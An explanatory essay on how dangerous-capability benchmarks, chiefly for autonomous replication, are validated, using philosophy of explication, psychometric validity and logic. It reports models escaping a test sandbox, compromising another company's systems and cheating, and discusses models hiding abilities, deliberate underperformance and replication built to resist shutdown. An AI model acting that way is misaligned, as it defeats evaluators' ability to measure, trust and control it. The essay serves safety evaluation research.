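# How dangerous-capability benchmarks are validated as measures of vague capability concepts

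## What it means for a benchmark to stand in for a capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that might cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. People describe these capabilities in ordinary words, but the tests consist of particular tasks, run in particular software, with a rule that turns the system's output into a score. Validating such a test means arguing that the score is evidence about the capability in the test's name.

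A *capability concept* is an informal description of something an AI system might be able to do, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, autonomous replication is roughly the ability of an AI system to create and maintain working copies of itself without human help. An evaluator might write ten tasks to test for it, such as renting a server, copying a large file of model weights there, starting the model, and noticing and repairing a crash. Completing eight of the ten would not settle whether a model could replicate autonomously.

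It is easy to confuse performance on a benchmark with the capability it stands in for. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, defines capability evaluations as tests of how AI models perform "against certain tasks". Read literally, that definition covers only performance on those tasks. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance-oriented evaluation, which reports how well a system did on a given test, from capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to infer the hidden property of the system that explains its results. In his example, one evaluator reports the share of mazes that an agent solved, and another reports the largest maze that it can reliably solve. Replacing some hard mazes with easy ones raises the share but should leave the largest solvable size unchanged. Dangerous-capability evaluators want something like the maze size, because they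 are concerned about a model's underlying ability to replicate rather than its performance on the ten replication tasks.

They also have to say who would be using the capability. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno asks what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. A laboratory with trained staff gets something different from the same model than a novice does, and in the case of replication the actor is the model itself.

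### What depends on the result

Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union to evaluate them to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This is the first of the duties under the article listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties, as the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A company that signs the Code must write a safety framework before it releases a model. The framework sets out what triggers an evaluation, which categories of risk the company considers and how it will mitigate them, according to the website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

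A benchmark score can help determine whether a company releases a model as it stands, adds safeguards first or waits, but it is seldom the only basis for the decision. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes risk assessment as a process of several steps, with model evaluations as one range of methods.

The Code also sets requirements for elicitation, the effort made through prompts, tools or further training to get a system to show its best performance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches what potential misusers could manage. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, drew up a template framework from the Code that includes standards for internal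 validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects testing practices that may promote the same three qualities. Internal validity means that a result is sound within the test itself and is not due to a bug or leaked answer. A company that commits to all of these standards may still need to argue that its replication benchmark measures replication.

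### The proxy claim and its two directions

The conclusion of that argument is the *proxy claim* that a given benchmark result shows that a system has, or lacks, the capability. To state it exactly, an evaluator has to fix the benchmark, a pass mark and the elicitation under which systems take the test. Let P be the set of systems that reach the pass mark under those conditions, and K the set of systems that have the capability. The proxy claim then consists of two claims, that every system in P is in K and that every system outside P is outside K. Either can be true without the other.

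- **A pass shows the capability.** Every system in P is in K (P ⊆ K). Only capable systems pass, and the test is *sufficient*.
- **A fail shows its absence.** Every system in K is in P (K ⊆ P). All capable systems pass, so a system that does not pass cannot be capable, and the test is *necessary*.

The ten replication tasks could misclassify a model in either direction. If the evaluator supplies a paid server account, a model may pass even though it could not have obtained money or an account by itself. If one task requires a software tool that a model uses badly, the model may fail even though it could have replicated another way. Adjusting the pass mark does not solve the problem. A higher mark can only shrink P, the set of models that pass, which excludes some incapable models but risks excluding capable ones too.

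The two errors have different consequences. When an incapable system passes, the developer delays a release or builds unnecessary safeguards, and people may take the next warning less seriously. When a capable system fails, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Burden lists overconfidence that a characteristic is absent as one risk of poor evaluation. Another is undue confidence in safety measures, which he thinks could put unsuitable systems into safety-critical settings.

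Real tests make errors, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Suppose that 30 of every 100 models like the one under test can replicate, that the benchmark misses one capable model in five, and that it passes one incapable model in ten. Then 6 capable models and 63 incapable ones fail, so a model that fails still has a 6/69, or about 9 percent, chance of being capable. If missing a replicator is more than 10.5 times as bad as keeping unneeded safeguards (63 divided by 6), the developer should keep the safeguards even though the model failed. The benchmark has nothing wrong with it by ordinary standards, but the fact that a model is probably incapable may be a poor reason to drop a precaution.

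Poor elicitation mostly weakens a failing score as evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model may look weaker than it is because it was given clumsy prompts or lacked tools, or because it hides what it can do, which is why the Code's elicitation clause also covers deception. Passing scores can mislead for other reasons. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which Musheno summarises, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A high score reached in that way would be poor evidence of the skills the tasks were meant to test, although the break-in itself, which the scoring rule did not count, was rather good evidence of cyber capability.

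### Carnap's explication

The proxy claim connects an inexact concept to an exact rule. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how the two can be related. In the procedure he called *explication*, one replaces an inexact concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum, which serves a stated purpose. *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* (Dutilh Novaes and Reck, 2015) quotes the four requirements Carnap set in 1950: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

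*Similarity* means that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the two, though there are limits. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines someone defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. This might do well on the other three requirements, but it would still be useless as a definition of intelligence. *Exactness* requires rules for using the concept, in a form that connects it with other scientific concepts. A concept is *fruitful* if it helps researchers formulate many general statements, such as empirical laws. *Simplicity* comes last, and is used to choose between candidates that satisfy the other three requirements.

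All four criteria are matters of degree, as *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, points out, and they can be traded against each other. In Carnap's example, the common-sense concept of a fish once included whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, giving up some similarity to the old concept because the new one was more useful in biology. Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a standing tension here, because the more new knowledge an explicatum gives us, the further it may have to depart from the concept it replaced.

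Much of a benchmark's exactness comes easily, because the tasks and the scoring rule are written down. Similarity and fruitfulness take more work. A replication benchmark would be fruitful if its scores supported general predictions, such as which models could keep copies running on unfamiliar machines. For similarity, the evaluator has to return to a step that Carnap put before the explication itself, using examples to clarify which use of the old concept is meant. The evaluator has to decide, for instance, whether a model replicates autonomously if a person gave it the server account, or if the copies run for an hour and then crash. Carnap also observed that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") through a comparison ("warmer than") to a quantity (a temperature in degrees). A benchmark starts with a quantity, sometimes before anyone has settled which systems have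 the capability.

In a passage that Chen quotes, Carnap held that an explication should be judged by whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another, rather than by whether it is right or wrong. That is a relaxed standard for a safety test. A government that fears replicating AI systems gains nothing from a "no" that depends on a narrowed definition, just as a ship's captain who fears hitting a very large fish gains nothing from learning that whales are mammals. Philosophers have long disputed whether explication in general changes the subject. For an evaluator, the explication has to stay similar to the original concept in the cases that people were worried about, even if it differs in others.

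### Validity

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with tests of people, and AI evaluators have adopted much of their vocabulary. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four kinds of validation that a committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished. Two of them rely on a *criterion*, an independent and trusted indicator of the attribute the test is meant to measure. To study *predictive validity*, the investigator gives the test, measures the criterion later and computes the correlation. To study *concurrent validity*, the investigator takes both measurements at about the same time. An employer may use a block test without caring whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as the score predicts something the employer does care about.

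*Content validity* does not require a criterion. The investigator defines a universe of possible test items and shows that the test is a fair sample from it, so that the tasks cover every part of the attribute. The test's validity then depends on whether one accepts that universe as a definition of what the test is meant to measure.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators must examine it whenever neither a criterion nor a universe of content is fully adequate to define that attribute. In their hypothetical example, a test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X may measure academic ambition instead.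 X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The case for the anxiety interpretation rests on the whole pattern of results, including the lack of correlation where the theory of anxiety predicts none.

Replication benchmarks mostly belong in this last category. The obvious criterion would be a record of which systems had replicated in the outside world, but evaluators hope to test systems before such a record exists. A complete list of what replication requires would serve as a universe of content, but people disagree about what belongs on it.

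*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Burden thinks two forms matter especially for AI. The first is validity across subjects. A written intelligence test may work well for humans, but a dog would score nothing on it, although dogs have some intelligence. A test built for people may be just as misleading for language models, either overstating or understating their abilities. The second is validity across situations, which is whether performance in a laboratory carries over to use in the world. Some psychologists treat external validity as part of construct validity. Separating them is useful here because a benchmark could measure replication skill well on a simulated network but give little idea of what would happen on a real one.

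### The Church-Turing thesis as a model of success

In one famous case, an exact definition seems to have captured an informal notion almost completely. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for every formula of a basic system of logic, whether it is provable. To show that none could, they needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure. The informal notion was an *effective method*, a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle carry out with paper and pencil, in a finite number of steps and without any insight or ingenuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) observes that the requirement about insight is the one unclear part of this description.

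In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proposed exact replacements. Turing's was computability by a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite set of rules. Church used two notions from mathematical logic, recursiveness and λ-definability. Although the three definitions look very different, they pick out the same set of functions. The *Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that this set contains every function whose values one can obtain by an effective method. The converse, that every function in the set has an effective method, is easy to establish, because a Turing machine program is a list of instructions that a person could follow by rote.

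Logicians have given three main arguments for the thesis.

- **Known cases.** Every effectively calculable function that anyone has investigated in this respect has proved to be computable by a Turing machine.
- **Agreement of independent definitions.** All attempts to define effective calculability exactly have picked out the same functions, though logicians differ over how much that counts for.
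- **Turing's analysis of a human computer.** Turing listed the essential features of a person calculating by rote, such as a finite stock of symbols and a limit on how many can be seen at once, and argued that a machine could do the work of anyone with those features.

The Church-Turing thesis identifies effective calculability with computability by a Turing machine. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, call it "a rare and unusually successful case of explication". They contrast it with the case of *feasible* computation, meaning computation that is practical to carry out. Computer scientists commonly equate this with computation in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The fit is looser because what counts as feasible varies with the context, and in one branch of the subject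 even reading the whole input is considered infeasible. Autonomous replication looks more like feasibility than effective calculability, since it also depends on how much time, money and outside help one has in mind.

The comparison with benchmarks is only an aid to explanation, but it helps keep the two directions apart. Effective calculability corresponds to the capability, and Turing computability to the pass mark. The thesis then corresponds to K ⊆ P, the claim that everything with the informal property meets the formal test. Church and Turing needed this claim for their negative result. They proved that no Turing machine solves the decision problem, and the thesis let them conclude that no effective method does. Similarly, a developer who infers from a failed benchmark that a model cannot replicate must assume that any model that can replicate would pass.

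Logic also has an example of that direction failing. An earlier class of functions, the primitive recursive functions, might once have seemed to include every effectively calculable function. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that people can calculate effectively but that is not primitive recursive. Anyone who had used primitive recursion as a test for effective calculability would have wrongly failed Ackermann's function, even though every function that passed was effectively calculable.

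The analogy is weakest in the other direction, P ⊆ K, which says that whatever meets the precise criterion also falls under the vague concept. In logic this needs almost no argument. For a benchmark it is as easy to establish only if the tasks amount to the feared act itself, such as a model actually copying itself across live servers and keeping the copies running. Cronbach and Meehl would have called that a work sample. Musheno notes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions, and that after the recent failures of containment they should not try to. Turing's third argument is also hard to imitate. He could list the limits on a person with paper and pencil, but an evaluator of replication would need a comparable list of the ways a system might obtain money, machines and access, and new services keep adding to those ways.

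Church had presented his proposal as a definition. The logician Emil Post objected that it was a working hypothesis, and that masking it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Post's objection also applies to an evaluator who calls a set of tasks "autonomous replication" and then reports the scores under that name. The evaluator has the further problem that models and the tools available to them change from year to year, while the set of computable functions does not.

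## Evidence from analysing the concept: definitions, components and bounds

The most direct way to defend a benchmark is to analyse what the capability's name means. For example, an evaluator works out what autonomous replication involves, divides it into parts and writes tasks for those parts. The evaluator can then cite this analysis as evidence that the benchmark measures replication. This is an argument for content validity, and the evaluator can make it before any model has taken the test.

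*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) borrows a scheme from educational testing. Under this scheme, benchmark makers should define the capability, explain how each test item produces evidence of it, and support that explanation, for instance by having experts check the items. The paper cites a study that found plain facts among the items in stereotyping benchmarks, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. A model that favours such a sentence has probably not shown prejudice. A replication benchmark would have a similar fault if it only asked models to explain how people rent servers, since a model could answer well and still be unable to rent one.

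### What it means to say that a model can do something

An analysis of "able to replicate" first needs an account of "able". In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from an old philosophical proposal that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. They adapt this to AI by proposing that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". They keep the quotation marks because their account doesn't depend on whether models really try.

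The condition about trying is there because both successes and failures can mislead. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Conversely, a model that refuses to write a phishing email may be able to write one.

On this account, the evaluator first fixes a way of generating test questions and a rule for what counts as success. The model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, perhaps some tools), its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task.

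Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether an output was directed at the task. The output should change when the evaluator alters the input in a way that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when the alteration does not matter, such as replacing "what is" with "what is the sum of". The model that always answers 57 does not respond to the change from 23 to 24, so its answer was not an attempt at addition. In a full evaluation, the evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures how often the rest succeed.

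Counting refusals as failures can change a result a great deal. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 times to start a copy of itself on a second server. The model refuses 90 times and makes 10 real attempts, 8 of which succeed. A benchmark that counts refusals as failures would score the model at 8 percent, while Harding and Sharadin's method, which counts only the real attempts, would score it at 80 percent. But they also think evaluators should be wary of ability claims that rest on a narrow range of attempts.

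The behavioural test could mistake a model that deliberately underperforms on a dangerous task for one that lacks the capability. For example, a model that can add but always answers one too high would pass the test for trying, because its output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. The evaluator would therefore record that it tries to add and fails. The underlying definition may still give the right result, since the best explanation of the answers might be that the model is hiding its ability, but the evaluator would need other evidence to find that out. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot show what best explains an output, and suggest that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

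The test is also hard to apply to long tasks. If an evaluator rewords an instruction to set up a server, the model might choose a different hosting company and take fifty different steps towards the same goal, but it would be odd to conclude from those differences that the model was not trying.

### Why elicitation is part of the claim

On this account, a claim about capability is partly a claim about elicitation, because a model has the capability if it would reliably succeed under *some* set of conditions. One prompt that produces reliable success is therefore enough to show the capability. To show that the model lacks it, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and sampling method. Since nobody can run them all, evaluators can only try several and argue that the rest would have done no better.

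Safety training makes this harder. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly leaves harmful abilities in place but makes the model less likely to try to use them. Clever prompts or a little further training can get the model to use these abilities again. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as strictly a new model, but if the retraining took very little computing power, its success is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability.

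They also consider a model whose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get it to try to produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Philosophers know the same problem from the human version of the theory. One repair is to say that the model has the ability only if some action is practically available to it that, if tried, would typically lead it to produce hate speech. The puzzle is mostly academic for evaluators at present, because they do not know how to establish that no prompt works.

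Harding and Sharadin leave benchmarks out of the definition of a capability because a benchmark is fixed, while the capability people care about depends on where the model will be used. They also list capabilities that may be impossible to benchmark, including some that would be dangerous to train a model to have. If they are right, analysing the concept can make a benchmark good evidence of a capability, but passing the benchmark would still not be the same as having the capability.

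### Why "reliably" needs a number

The definition needs the word "reliably" because a program that picks words at random will sometimes produce a correct answer. Harding and Sharadin say that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, and they do not set a figure. For something like hate speech, they say, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

The success rate that should count as being able to replicate depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose a model starts a working copy on 5 percent of its attempts. If it can keep trying after failures and the attempts are independent, 45 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of making at least one copy (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90). If the hosting company closes the account after the first failure, the chance stays at 5 percent. An evaluator who requires success in half of all attempts would clear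 the model in both situations, which would be a serious mistake if the model can keep trying.

The figure also determines how many attempts an evaluator needs. A model whose true success rate is 14 percent will fail 20 attempts in a row about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty straight failures are therefore far too few to rule out a success rate of 5 percent.

### A threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation

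In 2023 Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals (later METR), tried to set out what replication tests should measure. He presented the result as a rough personal attempt, comparable to a talk at a lab meeting, but it is a useful example because it gives a definition, a list of tasks and the reasoning that connects them.

The definition of *autonomous replication and adaptation* assumes that someone has set the system up in an unmonitored data centre, with a machine to run code on, internet access, a copy of its own weights and software, and a modest amount of money. The system meets the threshold if it can then fund and create copies of itself without supervision, and become plausibly resilient to people who want to shut it down. Wijk breaks this into several abilities. The system has to earn more than it spends, use the money to obtain more computing power, install itself on new machines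 and fix the bugs that come up, and adapt when conditions differ from those in training. It also has to combine these abilities so that each copy starts with roughly what the original had.

Whether a system could really evade a determined shutdown, or earn billions of dollars, is not something an evaluator can test in a laboratory. Wijk therefore makes four assumptions, each of which makes the threshold easier to reach than the real danger:

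- The system only has to go from one copy to a few. The evaluator assumes that it could continue from there.
- It only has to be *plausibly* resilient to opposition, for example by being hard to detect or by having several different sources of computing power.
- It only has to cope with moderate changes in the world, such as a website closing or a bank tightening its checks. As a guide, Wijk suggests the kind of change one might expect over a year.
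- Where a realistic test would be unsafe or impractical, it gets favourable conditions.

Judging whether a system meets even this lowered threshold is slow and expensive, so Wijk proposes fixed tasks as a stand-in. One list contains seven tasks that he expects almost any system above the threshold to manage, such as opening an email account and a cloud provider account, or installing a small, freely available language model on a rented server and checking that it produces text. A second list contains eleven borderline tasks, which many capable systems could do but which a system might fail and still replicate. Examples include building a booking and payment website for a freelance client, a job that would pay about $2,000, and rewriting the code for a model too large for one chip so that the model runs across eight.

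Wijk gives a reason for each task. He includes the installation task because installing a small public model is probably easier than installing oneself, so a system that fails the easy version should fail the hard one. This is the kind of justification Liu and colleagues ask for, but it rests mostly on one informed person's expectation of what a capable system could do. Wijk also points out that a system might not need to install its copies itself, since it could pay people to do it. That possibility weakens the case for the task. It also shows that the definition settles a question ordinary usage leaves open, since many people would hesitate to call replication "autonomous" if a hired technician did the installation.

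The definition applies to a whole system, meaning a model and its *scaffolding*, the software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. Harding and Sharadin would usually treat the scaffolding as one of the background conditions. Either convention works if the evaluator uses it consistently. When writing up results, it is easy to turn "this model failed with this scaffolding" into the much broader claim "this model cannot replicate".

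### Why scores on the parts do not fix the whole

Once replication has been divided into components, results on those components must be combined before they support a conclusion about replication. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of a capability only given some theory of how the capability produces the score. Most benchmarks report an average, which treats every question as equally informative. Jo and Wilson describe alternative models from educational testing in which each question draws on particular skills. In some of these models, a question requires all of its skills, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. In others, any one skill is enough because there are several ways to reach the answer.

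Replication mixes the two patterns. A system needs money, a machine and a working installation, but it could get the money through either freelancing or fraud. An average score doesn't reflect this structure. A model that always passes four of five stages but never the fifth averages 80 percent, yet it will never replicate if the fifth stage is unavoidable.

Even when a model scores the same on every stage, those scores don't determine how often it completes the whole task. Suppose replication has five necessary stages and a model passes each one 80 percent of the time. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent, depending on how the failures overlap. In 100 complete runs with 20 failures at each stage, the same 20 runs might fail every stage, perhaps because the model misread its instructions at the start, and the other 80 would succeed. If each failure fell in a different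 run, all 100 runs would fail. If the stages were independent, the success rate would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, but the stage scores don't show whether they are.

A model that can retry failed stages may do better than this range suggests. If it can notice a failure and retry each stage once, with the second attempt independent of the first, it passes each stage 96 percent of the time and all five about 82 percent of the time. But a mistake may also go unnoticed at first. For example, the model can misconfigure an account, still pass that stage, and crash two stages later because of it. Tests that start each stage from a clean state miss such failures.

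The stage scores do give one firm limit. In a single run, a model cannot complete the whole task more often than it passes the necessary stage it finds hardest. If it passes one such stage in 1 percent of runs, it replicates in at most 1 percent of runs. This makes necessary tasks especially worth looking for. The limit holds only if there is no other route and the test stage is no harder than the real one, and both conditions are demanding. End-to-end tests, such as multi-step cyber ranges where a model must carry out a whole simulated attack, measure the combined rate directly.

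### Kreisel's squeezing argument

In logic, necessary and sufficient conditions together seem to fix the exact boundaries of an informal concept, *logical validity*. An argument is logically valid when its form guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. The logician Georg Kreisel gave the argument for these exact boundaries in "Informal rigour and completeness proofs" (1967), which *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies as the classic source. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, presents Kreisel's reasoning for arguments in first-order logic, the standard formal language with "and", "not", "all" and "some".

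The argument places the informal notion of validity between two exact ones. The first is *provability*, which means that a person can derive the conclusion from the premises using the rules of a standard proof system. The second is *having no counterexample in the natural numbers*. A counterexample reinterprets the terms as being about numbers so that the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, "All A are B, some B are C, so some A are C" is invalid. If A is the multiples of four, B is the even numbers and C is the numbers equal to two, then all A are B and some B are C, but no A are C.

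Kreisel's reasoning then has three steps.

1. Every provable argument is valid. Each rule of the proof system preserves truth, so a chain of such rules does too.
2. Every valid argument lacks a counterexample in the natural numbers. If it had one, its form would not guarantee a true conclusion.
3. Every argument that lacks a counterexample in the natural numbers is provable. This is a mathematical theorem, which follows from the usual proof that first-order logic is complete.

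Every provable argument is therefore valid, every valid argument lacks numerical counterexamples, and every argument without numerical counterexamples is provable, so the three groups are the same. This conclusion doesn't require an exact definition of validity, because the theorem in step 3 leaves no arguments on which the informal notion could differ from the exact ones.

Philosophers disagree about how much this achieves. Hartry Field took it to show that the intuitive notion of validity coincides with the technical one. Smith replies that there is no single intuitive notion for the argument to work on. Untrained intuition does not settle, for example, whether a contradiction validly implies everything, or whether "the cup contains water" validly implies "the cup contains H₂O". Smith thinks the argument works only after people have partly sharpened their idea of validity, though it is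 still surprising that they do not have to sharpen it completely. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* contains the related objection that such arguments fail to pick out one informal notion of validity. The mathematician Tim Chow made a more general point on a logic mailing list. Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, observes that someone has to affirm that the informal concept lies between the two exact ones, and that this part of the reasoning is not mathematics.

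### The gap between necessary and sufficient tests

An evaluator can set up the first two steps for replication with a hard test that only capable systems pass and an easy test that all capable systems pass. Wijk's list of seven simple tasks could serve as the easy test. For the hard test, he sketches a third list of tasks that are probably beyond the threshold, such as setting up a custom data centre and running thousands of copies on it, or founding a start-up and raising at least a million dollars from reputable investors. He considers these tasks impractical to run.

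There is no counterpart to Kreisel's third step. A system can open a cloud account and install a small language model without being able to raise a million dollars, so some systems will pass the easy test and fail the hard one. The two tests do not settle whether those systems have the capability. Smith illustrates the same situation with the word "tall". Every man over seven feet is tall and every tall man is over five feet, but these facts do not settle whether a man of five foot ten is tall.

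An evaluator might try to establish the third step by experiment. If every model that passes the easy test this year also passes the hard one, and the first two steps are sound, then the tests have classified all of this year's models correctly. But this result covers only the models tested, so it is weaker than Kreisel's theorem, which covers every argument that can be written in the language. Next year's model might pass the easy test and fail the hard one.

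The first two steps are also weaker than they are in logic. Wijk expects only that a capable system would "very likely" be able to do his simple tasks, and the chance of failing at least one grows with the number of tasks. If 95 percent of capable systems would pass any given task, only about 70 percent would pass all seven, assuming independent failures (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70), and only 65 percent would in the worst case. An evaluator who cleared every model that failed even one task could then be clearing about a third of the dangerous ones. It is safer to clear only models that fail most of the list. Requiring models to pass more "necessary" tasks can look more thorough, but it makes passing the whole list less of a necessary condition for being capable.

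Defining the concept more precisely narrows the gap, much as Smith says it does for validity. For replication, an evaluator could specify the starting money, forbid hired help and require that copies run for a month. Fewer systems would then be unclear cases, and a realistic test might come close to being the specified act. But a system that can replicate only by paying human contractors might still be dangerous enough to matter, and it would fail this test. Later definitions of replication differ on choices like these.

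### What success and failure each establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues that a test can establish a *lower bound* on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better scaffolding or more training.

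Their main example comes from a test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, initially succeeded on only 5 percent of the problems. In Project Naptime, other researchers gave the same model new scaffolding, and it succeeded on 71 percent with one attempt each and 100 percent with several. Treating the initial 5 percent as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

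The lower bound is reliable only for the task itself, and only if the model did not cheat or succeed by accident. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another, so a pass supports a claim about replication only if the tasks are sufficient.

Interpreting a model's failure on a test requires more assumptions. In *Declare and Justify*, also from 2024, Barnett and Thiergart list what a developer must assume to conclude from failed tests that an existing model is safe: that the developer has thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the test tasks, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

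How hard these assumptions are to justify depends on who would use the capability. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a model, evaluators only have to be better than the criminals at getting results from it, and evaluators may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. In autonomous replication, the model itself is the actor, and Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators would have to get close to the limit of what it can do. They see no clear way at present to show that evaluators have done this, or to rule out that the model could find a route humans had not considered.

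They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, that outside experts review the justifications, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify the assumptions for autonomous systems, so a developer whose safety case relied on a model failing replication tests would have to stop, however badly the model had done.

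That seems too strong if it means that failure on such tests is only weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. A model that repeatedly fails to open an email account, even after skilled people with good tools have spent months trying to get it to succeed, is less likely to be able to run a covert network of its own copies than a model that opens one in a minute. Failure can make a capability much less likely without setting a strict upper bound. How much less likely is hard to say and depends on the same assumptions about elicitation and alternative routes, so Barnett and Thiergart's demand that developers write those assumptions down is reasonable even if one rejects the rule about stopping.

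### Whether conservative tasks are enough

Wijk's approach suggests a reply to Barnett and Thiergart. If the test tasks are much easier than real replication, a model that fails them must be far from being able to replicate, and imperfect prompting by the evaluators matters less. Wijk suggests that a developer could adopt a set of tasks of roughly borderline difficulty and make sure that no system built on its models completes more than some fraction of them, such as half. A worrying result would lead to closer study by experts, so false alarms would take up time but would not by themselves block a release.

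This is a good reply where difficulty is the main source of error. An easy task leaves room for clumsy elicitation, but the margin has to be wide. In the Naptime case, better scaffolding took one model from almost complete failure to complete success, so an evaluator who considered 5 percent comfortably below a 50 percent limit would have been wrong.

Easier tasks are less help when a system could reach the same goal by another route. A system that cannot build a website may still be good at persuading people to send it money. Wijk's borderline list covers several ways of earning money for this reason, but he says it is not exhaustive. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn a missing skill from material it sees while working, so a system that narrowly fails every component task could still be capable.

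Tasks can also be unintentionally harder than reality. In the task of running a large model across eight chips, Wijk forbids the system to use software libraries that automate the work, though a system in the outside world could download one. The restriction makes sense as a test of engineering skill, but a model that failed the task because of it might still be able to run a copy of itself. An evaluator who wants to call a task conservative therefore has to compare each of its rules with what a real system could do, including the rules that exist only to make scoring easier.

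Some developers use easier tasks as an early warning for future models. While models fail them, the developer assumes that the dangerous capability is still some way off. Barnett and Thiergart object that this works only if the easier skills appear long enough before the dangerous capability for someone to notice and act. A single improvement in training could produce both at once.

Conservative tasks are most useful while models are failing them. Once a model passes, the evaluator knows only that it is not clearly incapable, and needs the slower expert judgement that the tasks were meant to replace. Wijk expected this, and hoped that each expert assessment would lead to a new set of conservative tasks. These would have to be harder, which makes it more likely that some system could fail them and still be able to replicate.

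## Evidence from known cases

An evaluator can also check a finished benchmark by giving it to *known cases*, which are systems or people that everyone concerned agrees, before testing, have or lack the capability. If a system that has already replicated fails a replication benchmark, or one that plainly cannot replicate passes it, the benchmark is flawed. The evaluator can learn this without settling every detail of the capability's definition.

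Evaluators can check a benchmark against positive cases, which have the capability and should pass, and negative cases, which lack it and should fail. An evaluator who has tried a benchmark only on experts doesn't know whether beginners would pass it too.

### Two precedents

The argument from known cases for the Church-Turing thesis is that all the calculable functions logicians have investigated have proved Turing-computable. Turing himself supplied the first cases in 1936, when he proved that his machines can compute π, e and all real algebraic numbers, which are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The logician Stephen Kleene later added that every known way of building new calculable functions from old ones has a counterpart that builds new Turing machines from old ones. This makes the evidence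 stronger than a count of successes, because each confirmed function also supports the computability of all the others that people can build from it. Evaluators have no such rule for models. If a benchmark classifies two models correctly, that doesn't show it will correctly classify a third model trained on the outputs of both.

Even in logic, known cases don't prove that a formal definition captures a vague concept. Turing's student Robin Gandy pointed out that some genius might one day invent a new kind of calculation. Ackermann's counterexample to primitive recursion, for instance, appeared five years after primitive recursion was introduced.

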